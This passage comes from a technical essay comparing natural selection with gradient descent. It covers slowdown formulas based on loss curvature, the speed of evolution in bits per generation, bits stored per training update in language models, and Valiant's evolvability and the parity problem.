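best average gain = g²/(2πT)

Gradient descent has a different limit. Its learning rate has to suit the direction with the largest curvature, λmax, or the updates will overshoot there. With a learning rate of 1/λmax, each update lowers the loss by between half of g²/λmax and all of it. Whitelam uses the full amount, and dividing it by the gain from mutation gives

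slowdown = 2π × T/λmax

The ratio T/λmax is the effective rank. It equals N if the loss curves equally in all directions and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. For example, if a loss with 100 parameters has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other 99, the curvatures add up to T = 199, so the effective rank is about 2 and the slowdown is 12.5. If all 100 curvatures were equal, the slowdown would be 628.

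The factor 2π is approximate because the derivation assumes that selection keeps every mutation with a downhill part. Selection would reject some of these, because their sideways part raises the loss overall. For the even bowl, the formula gives 6.3N, while the exact result is 4.9N.

### The slowdown for a billion parameters

Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the kth largest is 1/k^a. A higher exponent a means that the curvature is concentrated in fewer directions. The formula then gives these slowdowns per evaluation:

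| Exponent a | Effective rank, N = 1 billion | Slowdown, N = 1 million | Slowdown, N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even bowl) | 1 billion | 6 million | 6 billion |
| 0.8 | 310 | 470 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 21 | 90 | 130 |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | 24 | 25 |

When the exponent a is below 1, the slowdown grows roughly as N^(1−a). At exactly 1 it grows with the logarithm of N, and above 1 it levels off. Whitelam simulated a = 0 and a = 1.3 on artificial losses with these spectra, and the results followed the predicted pattern as N grew by five orders of magnitude. The slowdowns for two losses with a billion parameters each can therefore differ by a factor of more than 200 million.

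The slowdown per FLOP is smaller by another factor of three, because a gradient update takes about as much compute as three evaluations. For a billion parameters, it is then about 45 for a = 1 and 8 for a = 1.3.

However, the formula compares mutation with plain gradient descent using a single learning rate. When it gives a low slowdown, that is partly because uneven curvature makes this kind of gradient descent very slow. Engineers usually train large networks with Adam or similar optimisers instead, and Newton's method could be far faster than mutation.

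### What is known about the curvature of networks

Whitelam takes the exponent's range, 0.8 to 1.3, from two earlier studies. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports eigenvalue measurements in trained LeNets, small networks that classify images, with exponents between 1.01 and 1.10 on four sets of images. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports power laws in trained language models too.

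Xie and colleagues based their fits mainly on the largest 1,000 or so eigenvalues, because estimating the many tiny ones takes a lot of computation and gives very inaccurate results. But the formula adds up all N eigenvalues, so the tiny ones matter a great deal. With a = 1 and a billion parameters, the top 1,000 contribute 7.5 to an effective rank of 21, and the other two-thirds comes from assuming that the same law continues. If the eigenvalues instead levelled off from the thousandth onward, at a thousandth of the largest, the effective rank would be about a million and the slowdown about 6 million instead of 130.

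*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) notes that several other indirect findings suggest an effective rank far below N, and that a low effective rank would improve the theoretical guarantees for zeroth-order methods generally. It adds that calculating the effective rank takes too much computation to be much help in choosing a method. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) describes an existing tool that estimates the distribution of eigenvalues in models with 10 to 70 billion parameters, so the assumption of a low effective rank can be tested at that scale.

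The power law also seems to come from training. Xie and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks did not have it, so exponents from trained networks may not apply early in training.

### Why more offspring help so little

The formula so far allows one offspring per generation. Whitelam also analyses a parent with M offspring, of which only the best can replace it. What counts is how far the best of M random mutations reaches downhill. Extreme values of a normal distribution grow very slowly with the number of draws, and for large M the best one reaches about √(2 ln M) standard deviations. Compared with a single offspring, progress per generation rises by a factor of about

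√(4π ln M)

This is about 9 for 1,000 offspring and 13 for a million, so producing a thousand times as many offspring makes each generation only about 40% more productive.

Extra offspring reduce the progress made per evaluation. A thousand offspring require a thousand evaluations but give only nine times the progress, so each evaluation achieves less than 1% as much as it would with one offspring at a time. The algorithm discards almost everything it has measured, because it selects the best offspring and ignores how the other 999 compared with one another.

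The square root applies when the mutation size σ stays fixed. With more offspring, the best one's mutation has a larger downhill component, so larger mutations become worthwhile. If σ increases with the number of offspring M, the gain per generation grows roughly in proportion to ln M, which is faster than with a fixed σ but still much slower than the growth in the compute needed to evaluate the offspring.

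An evolution strategy makes better use of a large sample than an algorithm that keeps only one winner, because it averages over all the perturbations, weighting each by its score. As long as the sample is much smaller than N, doubling it roughly doubles the progress from each step. Natural selection lies somewhere between these two algorithms. Many individuals breed in each generation, so a population keeps far more of the information in its members' successes and failures than the one-winner algorithm does.

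### Does hill climbing need exponentially many evaluations?

Song, Choromanski and colleagues (2021) make a much more pessimistic claim in *ES-ENAS*. They state that, on convex problems, the number of evaluations needed to find an accurate direction grows in proportion to N for an evolution strategy, but exponentially with N for hill climbing that keeps the best of a sample. If making progress also required exponentially many evaluations, mutation and selection could not train even a network with a few hundred parameters.

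Hill climbing makes progress through many slightly favourable steps, whose sideways components largely cancel, so it does not need an accurate direction in any one trial. A random sample will almost never contain one. With 100 parameters, fewer than one random direction in 70 billion lies within 45 degrees of the gradient, and the odds shrink exponentially as parameters are added.

To calculate how much this matters for the even bowl, suppose there are a billion parameters and a limit of a billion evaluations, and each method uses its best settings.

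| Use of a billion evaluations | Share of the remaining loss removed |
|---|---|
| One evolution-strategy step, with two evaluations per direction | About a third |
| A billion hill-climbing trials, one after another | About a third |
| One hill-climbing step that keeps the best of a billion | About 4 parts in 100 million |

When each trial builds on the last, hill climbing is therefore about as efficient as an evolution strategy. It is hopelessly inefficient only when it uses all its evaluations in a single generation. With enough processors, the evolution strategy could do all its evaluations at the same time, which would greatly reduce the elapsed time but not the number of evaluations.

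The theorem that Song and colleagues prove is also more modest than the claim. It compares one step of each method, with B evaluations per step and the best settings for both. When N is much larger than ln B, the evolution strategy's expected gain is larger by a factor of at least the order of

N / (κ ln B)

where κ is the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. With a million parameters, equal curvature in all directions and 1,000 evaluations, the factor is about 145,000. This is a large gap, but it grows in proportion to N and not exponentially. The exponential appears only as an upper limit on B. Beyond that limit the sample would be so large that hill climbing could simply search the whole space by brute force.

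On an even bowl, this result fits well with Whitelam's. The two differ when the curvature is uneven, because the theorem assumes a minimum curvature in every direction and treats each sideways movement as if it met only that minimum. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k, the smallest is 1/N and κ equals N. The guaranteed factor is then 1/ln B, which is less than 1 for any sizeable sample, so the theorem no longer shows that the evolution strategy is better. For the same eigenvalues, Whitelam predicts a slowdown of only about 130 for a billion parameters.

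The proof is also weak when the sample is small, because it assumes that small perturbations make the sampling error in the evolution strategy's gradient estimate negligible. This error remains however small the perturbations are, and only a larger sample reduces it. With one random direction, the estimate's squared length is about N times that of the true gradient, in line with a bound in Nesterov's paper. The theorem is therefore most trustworthy when B is at least comparable to N.

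Using rankings instead of scores does not explain the slowdown either. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, designed a method that uses only comparisons showing which of two candidates is better. Each comparison can be wrong, as long as its chance of being right exceeds one half by a fixed margin. On bowl-shaped functions with a minimum curvature, the number of comparisons the method needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to N. They also proved that no comparison-based method can achieve slower growth with N.

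Song and colleagues found that an evolution strategy beat the mutation-based algorithms in their tests on 19 standard functions when all the parameters were continuous. This is good evidence that averaging over a sample works better than keeping only its best member, but it does not show an exponential slowdown.

### Applying the formula to living populations

Whitelam calls the slowdown formula a plausible scaling argument for neural networks, not a rigorous proof. The formula assumes that the Hessian stays fixed near the path of the search and has only positive eigenvalues, but real losses curve downwards in some directions, and their curvature changes during training. The formula also compares the two methods' progress from the same point, so it does not give the total time either would need to finish.

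It also assumes that mutations are the best size at every step. That size is proportional to g/T, so it has to shrink as the population approaches an optimum. By the loss equation, mutations half the best size still make 75% as much progress, and mutations a tenth of the best size make 19% as much. Mutations that are too large are much worse. In an even bowl with many parameters, if mutations are ten times the best size, fewer than one offspring in 10,000 is an improvement. A programmer can adjust σ during a run, but organisms have much less control over the effects of their mutations, and many of these effects may be far from the best size.

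Another favourable assumption is that the better candidate always wins, but noise from genetic drift often prevents this. Jamieson and colleagues showed that if every evaluation has its own independent noise, a zeroth-order method needs at least 100 times as many evaluations to make its final error ten times smaller. A method with noisy gradients needs only about ten times as many. The speed ratio therefore keeps growing as the required accuracy rises.

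Duchi and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by using the same random sample for both measurements in a pair. An engineer can do the same by running two versions of a network on the same minibatch, so that an unusually hard batch affects both equally. Two animals never live through exactly the same events, so luck always accounts for part of the difference in how many offspring they have.

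The largest unknown is the curvature of fitness, whose full spectrum no one has measured in any species. Xie and colleagues draw a parallel between trained networks and working proteins, whose spectra also follow power laws, but a protein's spectrum describes the molecule, not how fitness changes with an organism's genes. Whitelam's formula gives a slowdown factor per evaluation of about 6 if one direction dominates the fitness spectrum, and about 6 times the number of heritable quantities that affect fitness if fitness curves equally in every direction.

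## How many bits per generation selection can add to a genome

Biologists can calculate an upper limit on the speed of selection from how much information it supplies, without knowing the curvature of fitness. Suppose every pair of animals has four offspring and two live to breed. Choosing which half survives is like answering one yes-or-no question, so selection supplies at most 1 bit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 blog post by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a pair with 16 offspring, two of which survive. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so the maximum is 3 bits.

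Real selection supplies less, because luck also affects which offspring survive. It is unclear whether a population of thousands can gain more than a single family can. Published estimates range from about 0.03 to about 10,000 bits per generation. Below, N is the number of individuals in a population, not the number of parameters.

### The cost of replacing one variant

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with a better one. *Substitution load revisited* sets out the argument for organisms with one copy of each gene. If a share p of the population carries a variant with advantage s, then s(1 − p)N of the deaths in that generation would not have happened if everyone had carried it. Haldane called these selective deaths, and they include offspring that were never born. Over the whole spread of the variant, from a starting share p₀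 to nearly everyone, they add up to

selective deaths ≈ N × ln(1/p₀)

For a variant that starts in one individual in 10,000, the total number of selective deaths is about nine times the population. The advantage s doesn't affect this total, because a stronger variant causes more selective deaths per generation but spreads in fewer generations. The multiple is different for organisms with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 as a typical figure. If selective deaths are a tenth of the population in each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations, which was Haldane's estimate of the average.

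Later authors thought this was too slow. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report the mathematician William Feller's objection that the cost may be much lower, because Haldane ignored the effect of selection on population size. *Substitution load revisited* argues that selective deaths can be a high proportion of all deaths, which would also allow faster replacement.

Motoo Kimura converted selective deaths into bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). Kimura defined the information in an outcome as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would happen by chance. Without selection, a variant's chance of fixation equals its current share of the population, p₀. If selection makes fixation nearly certain, the gain is log₂(1/p₀), or 13.3 bits for a variant that starts at one in 10,000. Fixing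 that variant takes ln(1/p₀), or 9.2, selective deaths per head, so each selective death per head adds 1.44 bits, whatever the starting share. Kimura estimated a load of 0.199 selective deaths per head per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, animals would have gained about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. This implies an average generation of about a year and a half.

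### How long a useful mutation takes to spread

Another 2007 post by Yudkowsky, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, illustrates the slowness of selection with two standard formulas for a new mutation with a small advantage s:

probability of fixation ≈ 2s

generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

As the variant spreads, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. The ratio has to rise from about 1/N, when there is a single carrier, to about N, when there is a single non-carrier. This increase by a factor of N² takes about ln(N²)/s generations.

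With an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the time is 2 × ln(100,000) / 0.03, or about 768 generations. A population five times as large takes only 107 more generations, because the time depends on the logarithm of the population size. With a 1% advantage and a population of a million, the time is 2,763 generations.

Most beneficial mutations die out before they spread through the population. The mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of fixation, because its few early carriers can easily die without offspring. (For a 1% advantage the formula gives 2%, twice the figure in the model that Otwinowski and LaMont cite, because the models differ in how much luck affects the number of offspring.) If copying errors hit a given DNA base once in 100 million births, a population of a million gets this mutation about once every 100 generations. With a 6% chance each time, the average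 wait for one that succeeds is about 1,700 generations, longer than the mutation then takes to spread.

Genes that depend on each other take even longer to spread. In Yudkowsky's example, variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also carry variant A. When 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, so B usually spreads only after A has spread.

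By Kimura's measure, fixation of a single new mutation in a population of 100,000 counts as 16.6 bits. Fixation takes 768 generations, so one gene contributes about 0.02 bits per generation. But thousands of genes might be spreading at once, and the rate for the whole genome depends on how many can spread without interfering with each other. Worden and MacKay disagree mainly about that number.

### One bit, or ten thousand?

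In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit meant to apply to both sexual and asexual reproduction. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a postscript to the 1995 paper, restates that a species whose pairs have b offspring on average cannot gain more than about log₂(b/2) bits per generation in the long run. Four offspring per pair allow 1 bit, and 16 allow 3 bits. The limit covers the whole body, so any one part, such as the brain, would typically gain a small fraction of a bit per generation.

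Worden counts information in the phenotype, meaning the observable body and behaviour. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has 1 bit more than one with an even mix of blue and brown. A species whose weights vary by 5 kg around the average has 1 bit more than one whose weights vary by 10 kg. Worden concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous and that a species can break the limit for a short time. For example, the descendants of a blind mole could quickly recover eyes if their genes still encoded them.

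The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has L sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Worden's rule would limit the gain from this selection to 1 bit per generation. In MacKay's model, the population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation without sex, but on the order of √L bits with sex, or 10,000 bits for a genome of 10^8 sites.

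The square root comes from the spread of fitness. In a random genome of L = 10^8 sites, about half the sites are good, and the number of good sites has a standard deviation of √L/2, or 5,000. The better half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it gains about 4,000 good sites in one generation. Recombination then reshuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can gain about as much. Without recombination, new variety has to come from mutation alone.

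### Does fitness add up?

Worden's main objection is that no real organism has additive fitness. How a protein folds is not a sum of contributions from its amino acids. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, and an eye or a brain works only if many parts fit together. Worden concludes that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

Making fitness a product would not by itself change MacKay's result. If every good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, the individuals with the most good sites are still the fittest, and the same half survives. The objection is stronger when the value of one site depends on others, as with Yudkowsky's variants A and B. Those genes have to spread in sequence, and recombination can break up combinations that work. Worden also points out that a population must first discover good variants, and MacKay's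 random starting population already has many of them.

Worden illustrates the slow case with a new sense organ or behaviour that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each worth a 2% advantage. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right variant by chance, and about 130 generations later half the population has it. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation. The rate is low mostly because Worden assumes that no stage can start until the previous one is half complete. Sex cannot speed up the spread of a single fitter variant, as Worden notes, but if the ten stages were independent, a sexual population could go through all of them at the same time, in about 130 generations, and gain 0.3 bits per generation.

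*Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* models bacteria that evolve on a smooth fitness landscape and pick up genes from their surroundings. In the model, recombination greatly accelerates adaptation in populations of intermediate size. The model agrees qualitatively with experiments on microorganisms in which the benefit of recombination rose with population size.

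MacKay's figure is best read as the rate under nearly ideal conditions. But Worden claimed a general upper limit, and one consistent model that exceeds it is enough to refute it, even if no species resembles the model. Worden's argument still holds only as an estimate for traits whose parts depend heavily on one another.

Estimates of how much brain design evolution could have produced depend heavily on this rate. Worden assumes 100 million generations of animal evolution and a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain, which gives at most about 10 million bits of brain design. The rapid growth of the human brain took only about 2 million years, so by this reckoning at most a few percent of its design is new. Worden infers that language must rely mostly on older abilities. At MacKay's rate, selection could have added more than 10 million bits in a few thousand generations.

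### The simulation that did not fit

In his speed-limit post, Yudkowsky used Worden's rule to calculate how much information a mammal's genome could keep. He assumed about 1 bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million bases. He also used the population genetics principle of "one mutation, one death". At equilibrium, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. A mild mutation spreads to more individuals before it kills one, so mild and severe mutations each cause one death. If every meaningful base needs the same share of selection, 1 bit can protect about 10^8 bases. At 2 bits per base, the meaningful part of the human genome would fit into 25 megabytes.

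Yudkowsky then wrote a small program to check the argument, and the results did not match it. In the program, each pair of parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the information a population could keep rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a tenth of the mutation rate allowed a hundred times as much information. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post not to cite the calculation.

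Yudkowsky, in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, explains the apparent flaw. Even if each mutation causes one death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that die tend to carry more than average. Suppose the average individual has n harmful mutations. With random mating, individuals differ from the average by roughly √n, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √n. If the genome has L bases and each mutates with probability u, a child gets uL new mutations. Selection removes mutations as fast as they arise when √n is about uL, so n is about (uL)². Most of the genome stays intact as long as (uL)² is well below L, or equivalently L is well below 1/u².

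With u = 10^-8, 1/u² is 10^16 bases, about 3 million times the length of the human genome. This figure is far too high for wild animals because it assumes that the least fit half always dies, but it still shows that the mutation rate alone does not limit the genome to 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky continued to regard about 1 bit per generation as a fair summary of observed evolution, though that is now an empirical claim rather than a mathematical result.

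### Breeding as a way to send messages

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, uses a thought experiment to define more carefully how much information selection can put into a genome. Alice, a geneticist in prison, wants to send a message to her colleague Bob, but she can only catch wild fruit flies and choose which ones breed. After many generations she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The amount of information is the length of the longest message that Bob can reliably decode. Bob may catch only one fly because every member of a species must carry the instructions for building itself.

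Watkins calculated this capacity for a population in which selection and mutation are in balance. A genome short enough for selection to keep most copies perfect can hold at most about 0.69/u bits, where u is the mutation rate per site. A long genome in a sexual population can hold about 0.115/u² bits. Without sex, the limit is on the order of ln(N)/u bits for a population of N individuals. With a mutation rate of one in 1,000 per site, these formulas give about 700 bits for the short genome, 115,000 for the long genome in a sexual population, and 6,000 for a population of 500 asexual individuals.

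The long genome holds more information even though selection controls each site only weakly. A million sites together can carry a clear message even if each is only slightly more likely than chance to have the letter Alice wants. This requires a population of at least about 1/(4u) individuals, or 25 million at the human mutation rate.

Watkins's result is about how much information a population can keep, not how fast the population gains it, but it explains the pattern in Wei Dai's simulation and quantifies the advantage of sexual reproduction.

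### A general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit on the rate of gain that does not depend on additive fitness. They measure information by how much selection changes the probability of each possible outcome:

information = sum of ψ × log₂(ψ/φ)

Here φ is the probability of an outcome without selection and ψ is its probability with selection. If a site has two variants that would be equally common without selection, and selection makes one of them certain, the site holds 1 bit. If selection raises that variant's probability only to 90%, the site holds 0.53 bits, and at 55% it holds 0.007 bits. A DNA site has four possible bases and can hold up to 2 bits, so the 3 billion bases of the human genome could hold at most 6 billion bits.

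Their limit is

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

C is the population average of w × log₂(w), where w is relative fitness. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for species in which selection acts on the choice of both parents. Producing the next generation requires kN choices of a parent, and C is the average information that selection puts into each choice.

If half the population has a relative fitness of 0.9 and half has 1.1, C is 0.0072 bits. A sexual population of 10,000 can then gain at most 144 bits per generation. If only the fitter half breeds, as in MacKay's model, C is 1 bit and the limit is 20,000 bits. MacKay's figure of 10,000 bits is therefore possible for a population of that size. When differences in fitness are small, C is about 0.72 times the variance of relative fitness, so doubling the variance roughly doubles the limit.

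The earlier limits were so much lower because they came from models without chance. In a population of 10,000, a single new mutation is certain to reach fixation only if nobody but its carrier breeds. C is then 13.3 bits for that generation, and selection adds 13.3 bits of information, so each unit of C yields 1 bit. Weak selection is far more efficient because drift already changes the variants' frequencies, and selection only has to shift the odds slightly. Hledík and colleagues show that each unit of C can then yield up to N bits.

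Their definition also explains how MacKay's population can gain thousands of good sites from 1 bit of selection per family. After the first round, each site has a 50.004% chance of being good instead of 50%. That difference amounts to about 5 billionths of a bit per site, so all 10^8 sites together hold about half a bit. But information grows with the square of the difference from 50%, so after 100 generations the genome holds about 4,600 bits. If recombination keeps the genes well mixed and the population is large enough to avoid losing good variants, nearly every site is good after roughly 20,000 generations, an average gain of about 5,000 bits per generation.

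One of Worden's objections fails under this definition too. Worden argued that fitness in MacKay's model can encode only log₂(L) bits because it has only about L different levels. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes whose effects add up to a single trait. The trait has 1,001 possible values, so by Worden's count it could encode about 10 bits. Selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, because it held the trait at values that would almost never occur by chance.

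Their proof also covers the phenotype, because selection cannot specify a body more precisely than it specifies the genes and the population that carries them. But the proof gives only an upper limit. With an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, which corresponds to a fitness variance of about 0.04, a sexual species could gain up to 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

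### How many bits an update adds to a network

A training run has much more information to draw on. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits. Ordinary text is more predictable, and if a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, seeing that token supplies 2 bits. At that rate, one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches of 94.4 million tokens would supply about 190 million bits for a single update, though the parameters can retain only a small part of this.

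In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can retain by training small language models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns to learn, so a model can improve its predictions only by storing the data. Each sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits. If a sequence can be encoded in 500 bits with the help of a trained model, the model must hold the other 204. They added up the stored bits across all sequences and enlarged the data set until the total stopped rising. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 binary digits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

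Other methods give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after a model has seen each fact 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels instead of random text and found about 0.8 bits, so the capacity depends on the task and the model.

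One of the networks that Morris and colleagues trained had 6.9 million parameters and stored about 25 million bits. Training took a million updates, so each update added 25 bits on average. The rate was probably higher before the network filled up. Each update processed 1.4 million bits of data, though much of this data repeated sequences from earlier updates.

Morris and colleagues mention a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If each update used 15 million tokens, training would take a million updates, and each would add about 29,000 bits, assuming that training fills the network completely. At 0.8 bits per parameter, each update would add 6,400 bits.

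### The ratio under each limit

The table compares 29,000 bits per update with each estimate for selection. The ratios per evaluation are for an assumed population of 10,000 breeding adults with 20,000 offspring per generation. Each update counts as three evaluations because of the backward pass.

| Estimate for selection | Bits per generation | Speed ratio per step | Speed ratio per evaluation |
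|---|---|---|---|
| Worden's example of ten stages | 0.03 | 1 million | 6 billion |
| Kimura, with a load of 0.199 | 0.29 | 100,000 | 700 million |
| Worden's limit for four offspring per pair | 1 | 29,000 | 190 million |
| Hledík and colleagues, with C = 0.03 | 600 | 48 | 320,000 |
| MacKay, with sex and 10^8 sites | 10,000 | 3 | 19,000 |

The choice of evolutionary estimate changes the ratio by a factor of more than 300,000, even though the figure for gradient descent is the same in every row. The ratio also depends on the size of the network. For the network that gained 25 bits per update, the ratio per step is 25 under Worden's limit and about 1/24 under the limit of Hledík and colleagues. Under that second limit, a generation could add more bits than an update. A larger population would raise the second limit but not change the information gained per life.

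Most of the evolutionary figures are upper limits or come from idealised models, whereas the figure for gradient descent is extrapolated from a measurement. If real populations gain fewer bits than their upper limit, the true ratio is higher than the one in the table.

### Bits of selection, bits stored and useful bits

The two sides of these ratios also measure different things. Worden's limit starts from bits of selection, which measure how narrowly selection chooses among the offspring. Part of that choice is always due to luck. Much of the rest goes into removing new harmful mutations, which maintains the genome without adding information to it. In the simulation with 1,000 genes, selection continued every generation after the total settled at 88 bits.

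The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter counts all stored bits, whether or not they are useful. In the experiments with random tokens, the stored bits helped predict only those same tokens. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models first memorise individual passages. Once they reach capacity, they store less about particular passages and begin to learn general patterns. A model that has learned how to add can answer a sum it has never seen, and the rule may take far less space than a long list of memorised answers.

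Information in a genome is more closely tied to usefulness, because selection only favours variants that help their carriers in some environment. But the number of bits does not measure how much a variant helps. A DNA position where selection has fixed one letter holds 2 bits whether that letter raises fitness by 3% or 0.1%.

Counting only useful bits could therefore move the ratio either way. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that English Wikipedia and a large collection of textbooks, totaling 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. The model with 8 billion parameters could hold twice that much, but no one knows how much of its capacity holds such knowledge. If a tenth of the model's stored bits were useful, the ratio of 48 per step would fall to about 5. If only a tenth of the 600 bits from selection went into lasting new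 adaptations, the ratio would rise to 480.

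## How the time needed grows with the difficulty of the problem

The ratios so far compare progress on one problem of a fixed size. For some families of problems, the ratio grows with the size of the problem, so no single number can describe it. Suppose one method needs n² steps to solve a problem with n inputs, and another needs 2^n. The second method is about 10 times slower at n = 10, a million times slower at n = 30 and 450 billion times slower at n = 50.

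Complexity theory, the study of the resources that computation requires, distinguishes polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, from exponential growth, such as 2^n. It usually treats polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. By this very coarse standard, Hinton's factor of a billion makes no difference, because a slowdown by a factor of N is polynomial. Complexity theory is therefore mainly useful for finding problems that one process can feasibly solve and the other cannot.

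### Evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, proposed a definition of what natural selection can achieve with realistic resources. An organism meets n conditions, each either +1 or −1, such as whether a cell is currently making each of n proteins. Every combination x has a best response f(x), also +1 or −1, such as whether to make one more protein. The genome encodes some response r(x), and

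performance = average of f(x) × r(x)

over the combinations the organism meets. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, a parent produces a limited number of variants, and each variant's performance over a limited number of experiences gives an estimate of its true score. If any variants beat the parent by a set margin, one of them becomes the next parent. Otherwise, a variant that did about as well as the parent replaces it. A class of targets is evolvable if this process almost always gets within ε of a perfect score, for every target in the class and from any starting genome. The definition also requires the numbers of generations, variants and experiences to be polynomial in n and 1/ε.

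Valiant proved that simple rules such as "make the protein only if conditions 1 and 4 both hold" are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Mutations add a condition to the rule, remove one or swap one for another, which gives about n² variants. The number of generations grows no faster than n log(n/ε), but the proof uses on the order of (n/ε)^6 experiences per variant, or about a trillion for n = 10 and ε = 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but a polynomial limit does not guarantee that evolution is fast.

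### Learning from correlations

Selection in this model responds only to the overall score. Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is therefore equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries, as Kanade (2011) notes in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. In such a query, a learning algorithm proposes a function g and receives the average of f(x) × g(x), with some error, but no individual examples.

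Suppose there are three conditions, all combinations are equally common, and the target f is +1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both +1. The query g = x₁ works out as follows:

| x₁ | x₂ | f | f × x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The average is 0.5. The query x₂ also gives 0.5, and x₃ gives 0 because the target does not depend on it. If the target is known to be a rule of this type, these three answers identify it, even with errors of up to 0.1.

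One half of Feldman's equivalence is easy to see, since measuring a variant's performance amounts to making a query with g = r. The more surprising half is that selection can carry out any algorithm that uses only these queries, given a suitable scheme of mutations, which real genomes may not have.

Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* had earlier defined a broader kind of query, which can also return statistics about the inputs alone, such as how often x₁ and x₃ occur together. These statistics help only if the algorithm is not given the frequency of each combination of inputs in advance. A linear separator compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, as a single artificial neuron can. Kanade reports that linear separators are not evolvable, even to slightly better than chance, when the frequencies are not given. The broader queries are enough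 to learn them.

This failure depends on scoring responses as simply right or wrong. If responses can take intermediate values and the score is the squared error, then

(r − f)² = r² − 2rf + 1

because f² is always 1. Averaging the errors of r and its opposite, −r, leaves r² + 1, which depends only on the inputs. Selection then has access to the missing information. Feldman showed that with nonlinear scores like this one, every class that is learnable from the broader queries is also evolvable.

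### Parity

In the parity problem, the target is whether the bits in a hidden subset of n input bits sum to an odd number. If the input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the subset contains the first, third and fourth bits, the sum is 3 and the answer is "odd". A guess at the subset that is wrong by even one bit agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs. The right subset therefore scores 1 and every wrong subset scores 0, however close it is.

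Guessing functions other than parities hardly helps. For any function g with values of +1 and −1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to 1, so at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation with g of 0.01 or more. With 50 bits there are about 10^15 possible subsets, so checking them all at that accuracy takes about 100 billion queries. With 100 bits it takes about 10^26. Leslie Valiant used a result by Kearns to conclude that parity is not evolvable, however the genome encodes the function.

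Parity is easy for an algorithm that can examine individual examples, because each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the subset. For 50 bits, 60 random examples are almost always enough, and solving the equations takes roughly 125,000 steps. The problem is also manageable for selection if few bits interact, because there are only 19,600 possible subsets of three bits out of 50.

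### What gradient descent can learn

A gradient also consists largely of correlations. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to one parameter is

slope = average of (r × r′) − average of (f × r′)

where r is the network's output and r′ is the rate at which that output changes with the parameter. Only the second average depends on the target, and it is a correlation with f. If the target is a parity of many bits, such correlations are close to zero for nearly every possible subset, so a gradient averaged over all inputs gives almost no clue to the right one.

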